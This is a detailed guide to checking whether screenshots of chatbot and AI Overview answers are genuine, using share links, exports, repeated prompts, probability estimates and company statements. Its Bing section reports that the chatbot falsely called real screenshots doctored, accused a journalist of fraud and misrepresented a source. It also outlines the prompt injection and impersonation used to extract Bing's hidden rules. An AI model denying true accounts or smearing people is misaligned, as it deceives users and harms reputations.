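Reloading the page removes an edit made with developer tools, unless a browser add-on restores it. Opening a fresh share link on the checker's computer avoids this problem, because the add-on isn't installed there. If the words on the two screens differ, somebody has changed the page on the owner's screen. If sharing is unavailable, as it may be on a work account, the chatbot's app on the owner's phone is a reasonable substitute, but the checker then relies on a device the owner controls. The checker never needs to ask for a password.

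A call can't show anything the owner deleted beforehand, such as the first message, and it shows only the current settings, which may have changed since the conversation. Having the conversation in an account also doesn't prove that the owner took part in it. Continuing a shared chat creates a copy in the recipient's account, so somebody could present a stranger's conversation as their own. The sidebar may help here, because a copy made last night should be among the recent chats even if the poster claims to have had the conversation in March.

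During the call, the checker can also ask the owner to request a data export, an archive of their data from the provider. The export may take a while to arrive, so it's best to request it early. The share link hides custom instructions, but OpenAI says that ChatGPT's export includes them. It also says that earlier versions of the instructions stay in the chat history after the user changes or removes them, until the user clears the old conversations. An export might therefore reveal an instruction that the owner deleted before the call, though OpenAI doesn't promise that.

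ChatGPT's export also has a file called shared_conversations.json, which lists each shared link with its identifier, the identifier of the conversation behind it, the title and the anonymity setting. The link's identifier should match the address the poster published, and the conversation's identifier should lead to the full record elsewhere in the export. If that record dates each message, a checker can use it to spot a conversation created after the accusation.

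A poster can edit an export before handing it over. JSON is plain text, so anyone can delete an instruction or change a date in a text editor, and unlike a signed record, the file contains nothing that would reveal the change. It helps if the owner downloads the export while sharing their screen and sends it immediately. The checker can then compare it with the shared page line by line. A difference might come from editing or from a later branch of the conversation, and a match supports only the parts of the export that the shared page also displays. The page doesn't show custom instructions, so an export is better evidence that a poster steered the chatbot than that they didn't. Some honest posters can't supply an export because ChatGPT Business workspaces don't offer them. For other chatbots, the checker can first export data from a test account to see what the files contain.

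A screen recording that the poster makes after the event ranks last. It shows much the same things as a call, but the poster chooses what to film, can rehearse, and can cut out anything awkward. Scrolling through an edited page doesn't undo the edits. If a call is impossible, the checker should ask for one unbroken take that begins before the page reloads and ends in the settings menu. The checker should also choose something for the poster to do on camera, such as opening a particular older chat.

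A recording made while the chatbot was answering is more valuable. It can preserve a message that a safety filter removed a second later and that a link or reload may not bring back. It also shows whether the user tried the prompt several times during the recording. If the owner has since deleted the conversation, the recording may be the only record left apart from the provider's. The conversation could still be staged, because custom instructions written the day before would not appear on the screen.

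## Repeating the prompt and interpreting the result

Anyone with an account can try to reproduce a screenshot by typing its prompt into the same chatbot and checking whether a similar output appears. This needs no help from the poster, and Google has recommended it to people who see odd screenshots of AI Overviews. But the test starts a new conversation, so it shows what the chatbot tends to say now and is only indirect evidence of what it said to someone else earlier.

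In July 2024, Facebook users shared screenshots in which Meta's AI chatbot said that NIWA, a New Zealand research institute, had been seeding clouds since the 1970s. *Inaccurate AI chatbot outputs fuel NZ cloud-seeding conspiracy claims* (Atkinson, 2024), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, describes asking the chatbot the same question, "does niwa use cloud seeding in nz?" The chatbot replied that it couldn't find any information on current involvement. NIWA's chief data scientist said the institute did no cloud seeding, and Atkinson rated the claim false without calling the screenshots fake. That was sensible, because one different answer is almost no evidence that the chatbot didn't give the answer in the screenshots.

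### Setting up the test

A useful test takes more care than typing the question once:

1. Copy the prompt exactly, including misspellings, capital letters and line breaks. If the conversation had earlier messages or files, include those too.
2. Before starting, decide what will count as a match and how many runs to do.
3. Use the same product, model and mode, in the same language and on the same kind of device. If the company has retired the model, a run on its successor tests a different system.
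4. Use a fresh account with memory off and no custom instructions.
5. Open a new chat for every run, because in an old one the model can see the earlier attempts.
6. Save every output, including the dull ones, with the date, time, model label and settings. List error messages and interrupted answers separately.

A chatbot's answer can depend on the exact wording of the prompt. In April 2024, the New York political magazine City & State tested Meta AI after obtaining a screenshot in which somebody had typed a lawmaker's name and the words "sexual harassment", and the chatbot had invented an incident. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chatbot fabricates sexual harassment allegations against US politicians*, the magazine tried the same pattern on more than a dozen lawmakers and got similar inventions in most cases. But City & State (2024) reports that when it asked a direct question, such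 as whether the person had been accused of sexual harassment, the chatbot often correctly said that it could find nothing. A checker who rephrased the prompt as a question might therefore have concluded that the screenshot was fake.

The chatbot did not invent allegations about very high-profile lawmakers such as the Senate leader Chuck Schumer, so a checker who tested only famous names would also have missed the fault.

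The rule for what counts as a match should describe the answer's content, for example "the answer says that the chatbot would resist being switched off", because a model is unlikely to repeat anything but a very short answer word for word. If it has an 80 per cent chance of choosing each word again, its chance of repeating a 50-word answer is 0.8 to the 50th power, or about one in 70,000. The rule should be set in advance, since a checker who wants a match may otherwise start accepting vaguer ones after many failed attempts. It also helps to have a colleague sort the outputs without knowing which result is hoped for.

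A fresh account keeps the checker's history out of the test, but it also leaves out anything in the poster's account that affected the answer. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of chatbots' health advice, mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. If the allegation is true, a checker with an empty account could have asked the same question repeatedly and received better advice.

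A second set of runs, using the settings the poster reports, can show whether those settings affect the result. If the output appears with those settings but not on a fresh account, the settings probably explain it. The poster may have staged the conversation, or may have honestly forgotten an old instruction. If the chatbot memory saved in the poster's account can't be recreated, failure to reproduce the output on a fresh account is weaker evidence that the screenshot is fake.

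Long conversations are hard to repeat because the chatbot's first reply will differ from the original, and the user's second message may then make no sense. If each of 20 replies has an 80 per cent chance of taking the conversation in the same direction as before, only about 1 per cent of attempts will follow the original to the end. Nobody could have expected to repeat Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing by typing his questions again, so failing to do so would not have shown whether his transcript was authentic.

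### Why an API run may differ from the app

Running a prompt 300 times by hand takes about five hours at a minute each, and the app may switch to another model when the account reaches a usage limit. A short script can finish the job much faster through the company's API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text directly to a model.

The API usually lacks much of what the app adds to the model. The company's system prompt may be missing or different, there is normally no memory of the user, and web search may be off unless the developer turns it on. The app may also have filters that remove an answer before the user can read it. The company may even run different versions of the model under the same name in the app and the API.

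*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that personalisation alone can produce different answers to identical prompts. That evidence compares real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions with stateless calls, in which the model receives the prompt with no history. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compared chat interfaces with APIs, argues that API tests don't give the necessary insight into how chatbots behave with people. It concedes that studying the chat interface is difficult and costly, which is why so many researchers use the API.

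A checker can't simply correct for the differences between the API and ChatGPT. *Challenges of Auditing* found the largest and most consistent gaps in readability, formatting and how the chatbot tried to keep the user engaged, but several of these reversed when the underlying GPT model changed. For example, a checker who learned in spring that the app was wordier than the API might find the opposite in autumn. The study recommends that regulators require companies to give researchers access to the system consumers use, in a form that allows large, repeatable tests.

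One advantage of using an API to check screenshots is that many APIs let the developer supply the earlier messages, including the chatbot's own replies. A checker with the full text of a long conversation can then keep those messages fixed and test only the last answer. A match shows that the model can produce that answer from that text. A failure to match is much weaker evidence, because something in the app may have caused the original answer.

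### What a run of failures rules out

Say the chatbot gives the output with probability p each time somebody runs the prompt. The chance of getting no match in n independent runs is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a match | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
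| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the true rate were above the limit, a checker would see this many failures in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. For 30 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. Atkinson describes a single attempt, which by this measure cannot rule out any rate up to 95 per cent.

A checker can easily miss an output even after running the prompt 100 times. If the chatbot gives that output 1 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 runs is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100), which leaves a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A checker would need 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

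The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of a match. Thirty runs on one account in one afternoon may not meet those assumptions. For example, a company may be testing two versions of a model on different users, and all 30 runs could be on the version that never gives the answer. Spreading the runs over several accounts and days helps. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so a limit based on 300 failures on a fresh account doesn't apply to an account whose owner has asked the chatbot to play a film villain.

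A few runs are enough to refute some claims. If a post says ChatGPT always answers "Yes" when asked whether it listens while the app is closed, one "No" to the same prompt disproves "always". Thirty "No" answers in a row make "usually" untenable for the conditions tested, though the screenshot itself may still be real.

### From failed runs to the probability of a fake

To work out how likely a screenshot is to be fake, meaning that the chatbot never produced the words, a checker also needs to know how likely a fake seemed before the test and how often the chatbot would give a match if the screenshot were real.

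Suppose a checker has 2,000 screenshots, half of them fake, and runs the prompt from each one 30 times. If prompts from fakes never produce a match, all 1,000 fakes will fail to match. If each real output has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a run, about 215 of the 1,000 real screenshots will also fail (0.95^30 ≈ 0.215), so 82 per cent of the 1,215 failures will be fakes. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, about 970 real screenshots will fail, and only 51 per cent of the failures will be fakes.

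The table gives the probability of a fake for longer tests, again starting from even odds:

| Rate if the screenshot is real | After 30 failures | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 57% | 73% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 51% | 52% | 57% |

Nobody knows which row applies. People share screenshots because the answers are unusual, and some regenerate an answer many times before getting one worth posting, so a low rate is often the realistic assumption. On the bottom row, failing to reproduce the answer in 30 tries changes the probability by less than one percentage point, so it is weaker evidence of a fake than it sounds.

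The conclusion also depends on how likely a fake seemed before the test. If a checker initially puts the chance of a fake at 10 per cent because the poster is a known and careful researcher, 30 failed attempts to reproduce the response raise that chance to only 34 per cent, assuming the chatbot would give the response 5 per cent of the time.

The figures are also somewhat too high because they assume that a fake never gets a match. A forger may invent an answer that the chatbot does sometimes give. Repeating the prompt can then produce a match for a fake too, so a run of failures is weaker evidence of forgery.

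### Rare outputs

An output that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about ten times in ten million, but almost everyone who tries the prompt will see nothing unusual.

If a chatbot gives an output only about once in a million runs, no practical amount of testing would show whether a screenshot of it is real. A checker would need about three million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the output once. If the probability of a fake was 50 per cent before testing, 300 failed runs would raise it to only 50.01 per cent. For claims like this, an hour spent getting the poster to open the original conversation is more useful than a week of repeating the prompt.

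A low rate limits what the screenshot can show about the product. A silly arithmetic mistake hardly matters if the chatbot makes it once in a million conversations, but the same rate would be serious for instructions that could get somebody killed.

### When the company has fixed the fault

A failure to reproduce an answer can also mean that the checker repeated the prompt too late. In a video posted on Instagram on 16 January 2024, a woman asks Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, "what are they spraying in our skies?" Alexa answers that nano plastics, aluminium and barium "are currently being sprayed into our skies". This matches the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft trails contain chemicals spread on purpose.

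The fact-checking site Lead Stories asked Alexa the same question two days later and got "Sorry, I don't know that one." That result alone would have made the video look doubtful, but Lead Stories' *Video with Alexa answer is not proof of chemtrails conspiracy theory* (2024) reports that Amazon confirmed the recording was authentic. A spokesperson said the answer was an error that the company had quickly fixed when somebody pointed it out earlier that week.

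Lead Stories found the same question elsewhere on social media, sometimes with different voices asking and answering it, which was some evidence that the video was real. Recordings that several people made on different devices before the fix can serve as a kind of reproduction. They are good evidence if the people worked independently, and a checker who starts after the fix should look for them.

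A fix may not cover every wording. On 1 February, another Instagram user posted a video of somebody asking Alexa why "they" are spraying aluminium in the sky. Alexa answers that the government does it, but that the reason is "not clearly stated". Lead Stories' *Alexa answers do not prove chemtrails conspiracy theory* (2024) says Amazon corrected this error too after learning of it. The user may have recorded the video before the January fix, but if not, that fix missed a very similar question. If an exact repeat fails, it is therefore reasonable to try a few close variants. A match on a variant shows that the chatbot makes this sort of mistake, and the checker should report that match separately from the exact test.

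The possibility that the company has fixed the fault limits how strongly failed attempts can suggest a fake. In the earlier example, with even odds and a rate of 5 per cent, thirty failures made a fake 82 per cent likely. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that the company would have fixed a real fault before the test, that figure falls to 62 per cent. More failures could never raise it above 67 per cent, because a fix would explain them all. The best time to run the prompt is therefore within the hour when the screenshot first appears, before anyone has told the company.

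The web can change as well. If a chatbot uses web search, publicity about a bad answer can make the answer disappear without any action by the company. But when the charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, multiple models gave misinformation even though Full Fact had already written about those claims.

### Repeating a Google search

AI Overviews are especially hard to test by repeating a search, because both the wording and the pages behind it can change between searches. For *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the charity Full Fact searched for stills from misleading videos with Google Lens, which takes an image as the query. For at least ten clips, the overviews failed to recognise inauthentic footage or made false claims about it. The overviews also changed each time Full Fact searched for the same thing, so it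 often couldn't get consistent answers.

A tiny change in the query could greatly change the result. Full Fact searched for two frames taken moments apart from the same clip of the military video game Arma 3. One overview described a weapon intercepting incoming projectiles, and the other described a SpaceX rocket launch. Someone trying to check a screenshot of the weapon overview by pausing the video a moment later could easily have got the rocket launch instead.

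Google told Full Fact that it had reproduced some of the errors. It blamed the visual search results, which combined a matching picture with false posts about it, rather than the overviews. Full Fact had also seen the errors that Google didn't mention reproducing, so those were real too.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) repeated 100 typed queries and found that the sources returned by AI Overviews and Gemini were less consistent across runs, devices and locations than those in ordinary Google results. It measured consistency partly by Jaccard similarity, the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. If two overviews each use ten sources and share six, the similarity is 6 divided by 14, or 0.43. AI Overviews also used more sources on phones than on desktops, an average of 10.38 compared with 9.42, so a checker should test a phone screenshot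 on a phone.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search answers based on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, even when the wording of the answers stayed similar. Results from smaller Reddit communities were considerably less reproducible than results from larger ones. Many absurd AI Overviews answer odd questions that few people have written about, so they may vary more than tests with popular questions would suggest. Although this is an inference from Reddit data, it is a reason to run an obscure query more times.

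Sometimes the second search shows no overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 17,867 pairs of searches, each using the same query from Google's lists of trending searches on different days. In 95.92 per cent of the pairs, an overview appeared both times or neither time. That figure overstates how reliably overviews reappear, because it includes queries that never had one. If a fifth of the searches had an overview, and the roughly 4 per cent of disagreements were split evenly between overviews appearing and disappearing, about one overview in ten would have been missing the next time. The comparison also doesn't show how often the wording stayed the same.

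### When the prompt produces a match

A successful repeat proves that the chatbot can produce this kind of output under the test conditions, which rebuts the objection that it never would. The screenshot could still be fake, because a forger can write the kind of answer the chatbot really gives. For example, someone who has read that a chatbot invents scandals about politicians could easily fake a screenshot about another politician, and repeating the prompt might well produce a similar answer.

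The chatbot invented stories about many different lawmakers when City & State magazine tested it, so the fault was plainly real whether or not anyone had tampered with the first screenshot. Because this evidence didn't depend on the screenshot being genuine, it couldn't authenticate it. Showing that the fault exists may be enough for a journalist writing about the chatbot, but not for a lawmaker who wants to know whether it made a particular accusation on a particular day.

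A checker should also rule out the screenshot itself as the source of the match. If the image has gone viral, a chatbot with web search may find articles about it and repeat the quotation. Any links under the answer can reveal this, and the checker can also rerun the prompt with search off. If the match disappears, the publicity may have caused it, but a genuine answer that drew on the web would disappear too.

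The number of matches gives a rough idea of how often the output occurs, as long as the checker has also kept the answers that didn't match. Three matches in 30 runs suggest a rate of 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 27 per cent. The checker should publish the 27 other answers along with the three matches.

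## Asking the company, and why the chatbot's own word does not count

Repeating a prompt shows what a chatbot does now. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to check what it did at the time in the provider log, the company's stored record of the conversation. Outsiders rarely see that log and usually get only a short statement from the press office. The statement's value depends on whether anyone checked the log before writing it.

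Asking the chatbot itself is quicker but close to worthless. In February 2023, Bing's chatbot repeatedly called genuine screenshots fake.

### The AI Overviews of May 2024

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024, and about a week later, screenshots of terrible answers spread widely on social media. According to Know Your Meme's *Google Search AI Overviews / Gemini AI Overview*, a screenshot of an answer about adding glue to cheese appeared on X on 22 May and got more than 106,000 likes in two days. The next day, another user posted an answer saying that dogs could safely stay in cars, which got more than 51,000 likes in a day. Know Your Meme presents both answers as real. Google later acknowledged the glue answer but denied that AI Overviews had produced the one about dogs.

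Google's first response was vague. *Get the rocks out!* (Barrabi, 2024), a New York Post report from 29 May, quotes the company as having seen examples that were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". "Doctored" means that somebody altered an image, whereas "couldn't reproduce" means only that Google's staff tried the search and saw something else, which is weak evidence of a fake.

Google was more specific a day later. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in the blog post *AI Overviews* that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". She named three topics on which Google had supposedly given dangerous advice and wrote, "Those AI Overviews never appeared." She also admitted that some of the strange answers were real.

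The table sorts the best-known images by what the post says about them.

| Subject | Advice or claim in the image | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Eat at least one small rock a day | Real |
| Pizza | Mix about an eighth of a cup of glue into the sauce | Real |
| Dogs | They can safely stay in cars | Never appeared |
| Pregnancy | Smoke two to three cigarettes a day | Never appeared |
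| Depression | Jump off the Golden Gate Bridge | Never appeared |
| Barack Obama | He was the only Muslim president of the US | Not mentioned |
| Kidney stones | Drink urine | Not mentioned |

The post matches the images less closely than the table suggests. Reid named depression as a topic but didn't mention the bridge, so applying her denial to that image is an inference, though a safe one. She confirmed an overview for the question "How many rocks should I eat?", but the question in the screenshot Barrabi describes is how many a child should eat. Her confirmation makes that screenshot very believable without confirming its exact words. The post doesn't cover the last two rows, and Google's silence on them is neither an admission nor a denial.

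Reid explained where the rocks answer came from. Hardly anyone had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and few web pages discussed it seriously. A company that makes geological software had republished a satirical article about eating rocks, and the overview linked to that page. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum. A checker can trace an answer to its source page without Google's help. A matching page is decent evidence that an overview is real, but it isn't conclusive, because a forger can base a fake on the same page.

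### How the bridge answer became a fact

Several outlets reported the Golden Gate Bridge answer as real, in some cases while reporting that Google had denied it.

Android Authority's *AI Overviews fiasco* (2024), published on the same day as Google's post, describes the AI suggesting a jump off a bridge as a solution for depression. It later reports Google's claim that many of the screenshots were fake, but doesn't connect that claim to the bridge answer. Quartz lists the bridge answer among the viral responses that AI Overviews had given, then quotes Reid denying that Google had returned dangerous results about depression. It doesn't point out that these statements contradict each other.

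The New Daily's *Google and OpenAI argue that AI fabrications are an ‘inherent feature’*, an Australian article, does not mention the denial. It says users "received" the advice to jump, and it credits a picture of pregnancy advice to Google, as if the company had supplied it. The page now has a 2026 copyright notice but still no correction.

The smoking image spread in a similar way. Complex's *People Share the Dumbest Google Search Results Using AI Tool* repeats the cigarette advice, citing The Verge, which had reported that Google was manually disabling overviews after posts on X. The removal of an answer is weak evidence that the answer existed, because a company has good reason to switch off a feature for a dangerous question whether or not the screenshot is real.

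The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* also overstates Google's claim. It correctly quotes the company as saying that a "very large number" of the shared examples were fake, but then states that Google says most of them were. Reid gave no proportion, and a "very large number" could mean many copies of a few fakes, even if every other screenshot were real.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on Google

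Reporters who ran their own searches had better evidence than those who described social media posts. Fortune (2024) quotes an overview that a reporter saw first-hand: "Eating the right rocks can be good for you". Google's admission is therefore not the only evidence for the rocks answer.

Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers* describes typing "health benefits of" followed by a bad idea, which anybody could try. A question that assumes there are benefits tends to produce an answer that lists some. A search for the health benefits of nose picking produced an overview saying that eating mucus might help prevent cavities and stomach ulcers. The overview's main source was a Wikipedia article, which the reporter could open and compare with the overview.

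These searches establish that Google gave absurd health advice in May 2024, but they don't cover dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant or depression. *Auditing Google’s AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), a later study of answers about pregnancy and baby care, found medical safeguards in only 11 per cent of the overviews. That makes careless pregnancy advice from Google plausible, but leaving out a warning is very different from recommending cigarettes, and the study can't show what the system did a year earlier.

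Reid suggested that anyone who saw one of the denied screenshots run the search themselves. This was a poor test by then, because the same post announced more than a dozen technical changes, including new restrictions on when overviews appear for health questions.

Google's denial is probably true. It is specific, Reid made it alongside several embarrassing admissions, and one user with a screen recording could have disproved it. But her post doesn't explain how Google knew that the overviews had never appeared. To establish that, Google would have to search a complete record of the overviews it had shown, including those for slightly different wordings of each query, and Reid didn't claim that anyone had done so.

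Reid did give one figure, that Google had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. 100 million such queries could still include about 14 violations. Each query counts once, however many people typed it. She didn't say whether advice to eat rocks violates those policies.

### Bing's false denials

In February 2023, Stanford student Kevin Liu used prompt injection to get Bing's new chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, then got much the same list by claiming to be an OpenAI developer. The instructions named the chatbot Sydney and included a rule against disclosing that name.

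A chatbot can invent a list of instructions as easily as anything else, so the screenshots could have been genuine images of made-up rules. *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, argues against this on the grounds that several people had obtained effectively the same document by different methods. This is a strong argument, because an invented list would normally change from one attempt to the next, and this one had dozens of rules in nearly the same words and order.

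Microsoft then confirmed that the rules were genuine. BGR's *Bing's secret AI rules powering its ChatGPT-like chat have been revealed* (2023) reports that Caitlin Roulston, the company's director of communications, told The Verge they were "part of an evolving list of controls". She did not confirm any particular image, but Liu could hardly have guessed dozens of unpublished rules, so her statement makes it nearly certain that his technique had worked.

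But when users asked the chatbot about news reports of the attack, it called Liu's screenshots fabricated. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* quotes a longer reply it gave Gareth Corfield, a journalist at the Telegraph. "The screenshots and transcripts are fake and doctored," the chatbot wrote. It accused Benj Edwards, who had covered the story for Ars Technica, of creating a hoax, and called him "a liar and a fraud".

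A reporter for Tom's Hardware had a similar conversation. The chatbot called the Ars Technica article a hoax, then said the same about Kevin Roose's account of his conversation with it. It cited the media-rating organisation Ad Fontes Media as evidence that Ars Technica was unreliable, but the page it linked to rated Ars Technica as reliable. Much later in the conversation, it admitted the attack it had denied, writing that it had not been vulnerable to prompt injection "until some people discovered a way".

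Other Bing screenshots from that month looked like pranks. In one set, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot insisted the film wasn't out yet because the year was 2022, suggested the user's phone might have a virus, and demanded an apology. Willison wondered whether the user had faked them, but decided the images were real because they fitted other examples and the user's comment history looked ordinary. The comment history is the better reason, since a forger could have imitated the other examples.

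Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, provided better evidence. According to a Verge report archived in the AI Incident Database, he asked the chatbot about a different film, *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, and got the same argument about the date, including the line "I'm not gaslighting you". His test showed that the chatbot behaved this way, but not that it had sent those particular messages to Curious_Evolver.

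Microsoft never publicly reviewed the screenshots one by one. It blamed the behaviour on long sessions of 15 or more questions, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. That amounts to admitting the behaviour was real, but it doesn't authenticate any particular image. A forger could have added a fake that week without anyone at Microsoft contradicting it.

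The coverage of Bing's launch contains no documented case of a fabricated Bing screenshot going viral. There may well have been some, because the real ones were so odd that a fake would not have stood out. But the best-documented false claims about screenshots in the Bing episode are those the chatbot made about real ones.

### Why a chatbot can't vouch for another conversation

Bing's chatbot couldn't have verified Liu's screenshots. Another user's conversation isn't in the model's context, and the model can't access the provider's logs unless the company has built a tool for that.

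A model also doesn't learn from a conversation as it happens. The company would have to include the text in a later round of training, and even then the model might not reproduce it accurately. According to the leaked rules, Bing's internal knowledge ended at "some point in the year 2021", well over a year before Liu typed his prompt. The chatbot's only information about his conversation came from web searches, so when it called an article false, its only evidence was that article and others like it.

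The chatbot probably issued a denial instead of writing that it didn't know partly because the rules described the instructions as "confidential and permanent" and told it to refuse to reveal them. A denial fits that description, unlike a report that it had revealed them. This is a guess from the wording of the rules, but it would explain why the chatbot was so insistent about this subject in particular.

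Chatbots are just as unreliable about their own memory. Another Reddit user, yaosio, asked Bing's chatbot whether it could remember their previous session. It replied that it stored all its conversations and could recall them at any time. When yaosio told it to go ahead, it introduced the conversation, displayed an empty box, and then wrote that it must have lost some of its memories. Willison was reasonably confident that these screenshots were genuine too. The chatbot's claim that it stored every conversation was only text the model had generated in answer to a question.

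A chatbot's admission that it wrote something is no better as evidence than its denial. When the Reddit user SentuBill asked ChatGPT whether it had messaged first, it answered yes, but the reply did not help establish what had happened. A checker who asks "You said this, didn't you?" may get an apology for something the chatbot never wrote. Asking why it said something has the same problem, because the model will usually produce a reason whether or not it has any information about the cause.

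A chatbot can sometimes look things up. If it can access the account's past chats, it may find the conversation. The account holder should then open that conversation and ignore the chatbot's description. If the chatbot finds a company statement on the web, the checker should read the statement. The chatbot can also reread earlier messages in the current conversation if they are still in the context.

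Even then, the chatbot may not have access to deleted text. The Tom's Hardware reporter saw Bing's chatbot begin to answer that it would make Liu "regret it", or words to that effect, but the text disappeared before the reporter could capture it. When the reporter asked again, the chatbot wrote that it was not allowed to harm anyone. Only a screen recording, or Microsoft's log if it kept erased text, could have shown the wording of the first answer.

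A reply from a company's support chatbot is also generated text, so a checker shouldn't quote it as the company's position.

### The message saying Claude had reported a user

In January 2026, a post on X claimed that Anthropic had banned a user of its chatbot, Claude. The viral message said that the user had been banned and reported to the authorities. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic* carries the headline "Viral Claude 'Banned and reported to authorities' message isn't real" and opens by reporting that the company denied banning legitimate accounts.

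Those are separate denials, and the first is easier to believe. Anthropic writes the notices it shows to banned users, so it can check whether one of them contains those words without finding the user's conversation or knowing who the user is. That makes it about as good a source on this as there can be. Whether it has banned legitimate accounts is a much broader question, and an honest company can answer it wrongly if it doesn't yet know about its mistakes.

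Anthropic has suspended accounts by mistake. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Pato Molina, chief technology officer of the Argentine financial technology company Belo, said Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the firm's Claude accounts. Anthropic cited policy violations without specifying them, but later restored access and treated the suspension as a false positive. A fake ban message can therefore circulate alongside real complaints about unjustified bans, and disproving the message doesn't refute the complaints.

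Anthropic's denial that the viral message was real also doesn't mean that the company never contacts the authorities. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on hacking, fraud and other abuse of Claude, the company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

Outsiders can compare the message with real notices. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, Hugo Daniel shows the error he received in Claude's coding tool, which includes the sentence "This organization has been disabled." It contains no threat and no mention of the police. But this is one notice from one product, and Anthropic may word its emails or chat app messages differently. Daniel also seems to have replaced part of the error with an ellipsis, so his copy would fail a test for valid JSON even though he probably copied the rest faithfully.

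A language model can write "I have reported you to the authorities" in an ordinary reply even if no report has been made, so a real screenshot of those words does not prove that anyone was reported. Bing's chatbot threatened to report von Hagen in this way. It therefore matters whether the words appear in the chatbot's answer or in a notice from the software around it, and a checker should ask the company about the two separately.

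### How much a company's word is worth

Providers have an obvious interest in what the public believes about a screenshot, since a company would rather an image of its product recommending suicide were fake. Willison writes in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* that he has heard of AI companies talking internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning faults whose biggest risk is an embarrassing image, though this is hearsay.

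A confirmation is usually stronger evidence than a denial, because a company gains nothing by admitting to something its product didn't do. Suppose a newsroom asks a company about 200 alarming screenshots, half of them fake. If the company checks its logs carefully, it might deny 95 of the fakes and, by mistake, 5 of the real ones, so 95 per cent of its denials are right. If it instead denies most things that look bad, it might reject the same 95 fakes along with 60 real ones, and only 61 per cent of its denials are right (95 out of 155). But if it confirms the other 40 real screenshots and, by accident, one fake, about 98 per cent of its confirmations are still right (40 out of 41).

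OpenAI and Google give the newsroom the same kind of statement, so it has to find out how each company checked. Details help, such as OpenAI's description of the user's prompts in the "Russian troll" case. Google's post explains the real overviews in detail but barely discusses the ones Google denied.

Many statements mix an admission with a defence, and the two are best weighed separately. In the Copilot dispute, Microsoft's admission that the replies were real is credible because it went against the company's interest. Its claim that users had provoked the replies needs separate evidence because it was self-serving.

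A company has reason to be careful about calling a conversation fake, because a user with a share link or a recording can quickly embarrass it if the claim is false. That risk is lower with AI Overviews, which may leave the user no conversation to share.

Even an honest company with a complete log can't always explain a chatbot's answer, because the log can show what the model received and wrote, but not why it gave that reply. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) covers a habit that, according to its headline, nobody seems to fully understand, "including Anthropic". If a company confirms that a chatbot's words are real but can't explain them, that is no reason to doubt the confirmation.

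The log may also be incomplete. A user can delete a conversation, and the company may remove its copy after a while. If the company searches the wrong account or the wrong day, it will find nothing even though the conversation took place, so a denial based on a failed search is only as reliable as the information used in the search.

### What to send and what to ask

"Is this screenshot real?" is a bad question, because a spokesperson can answer it truthfully in several ways. "No" might mean that the chatbot never produced the words, that somebody cropped the image, or that the user had asked for a performance. A checker will get further by sending enough detail for somebody to find the record:

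- the original image and the words typed out as text;
- the date, time and time zone of the answer, and the product and model label;
- the conversation identifier, which is often the string of characters in the conversation's web address, together with any share link;
- for an AI Overview, which may have no conversation identifier, the exact query, the country, the language and the type of device;
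- the account holder's written permission for the company to look at the conversation and discuss it.

The account holder's permission matters because a company can reasonably refuse to discuss a customer's private chat with a stranger. The account holder can also send the request and forward the reply. If the poster won't give permission, the company's refusal to comment isn't evidence that it has something to hide.

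The questions should then be separate, so that an answer to one can't pass for an answer to another:

1. Did your system generate these exact words, and did it display them to the user?
2. What did the model receive before it wrote them? This includes earlier messages, custom instructions, memory, files and retrieved pages, as well as any instructions from the company that were unusual at the time.
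3. Did the user edit a prompt, regenerate the answer or delete a message?
4. How do you know? Did somebody read the provider log, search for the text, repeat the prompt, or only look at the picture?
5. Which images does your statement cover?
6. Have you changed anything since, and if so, when?
7. How often has the system given a similar answer?
8. Will you let the account holder or an independent person see the record?

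Companies will often decline the last request, and a court can sometimes compel what a reporter can only ask for. The fourth question is the one to press, since it costs the company little to answer and determines how much the rest is worth. Press offices tend to use a few stock replies, which are easy to over-read:

| Reply | What it supports | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| "We couldn't reproduce it." | Very little by itself | How many times did you try, on which version, and was it before or after any fix? |
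| "We found no record of it." | A fake, if the search was thorough | Which account and dates did you search, and do you keep deleted chats? |
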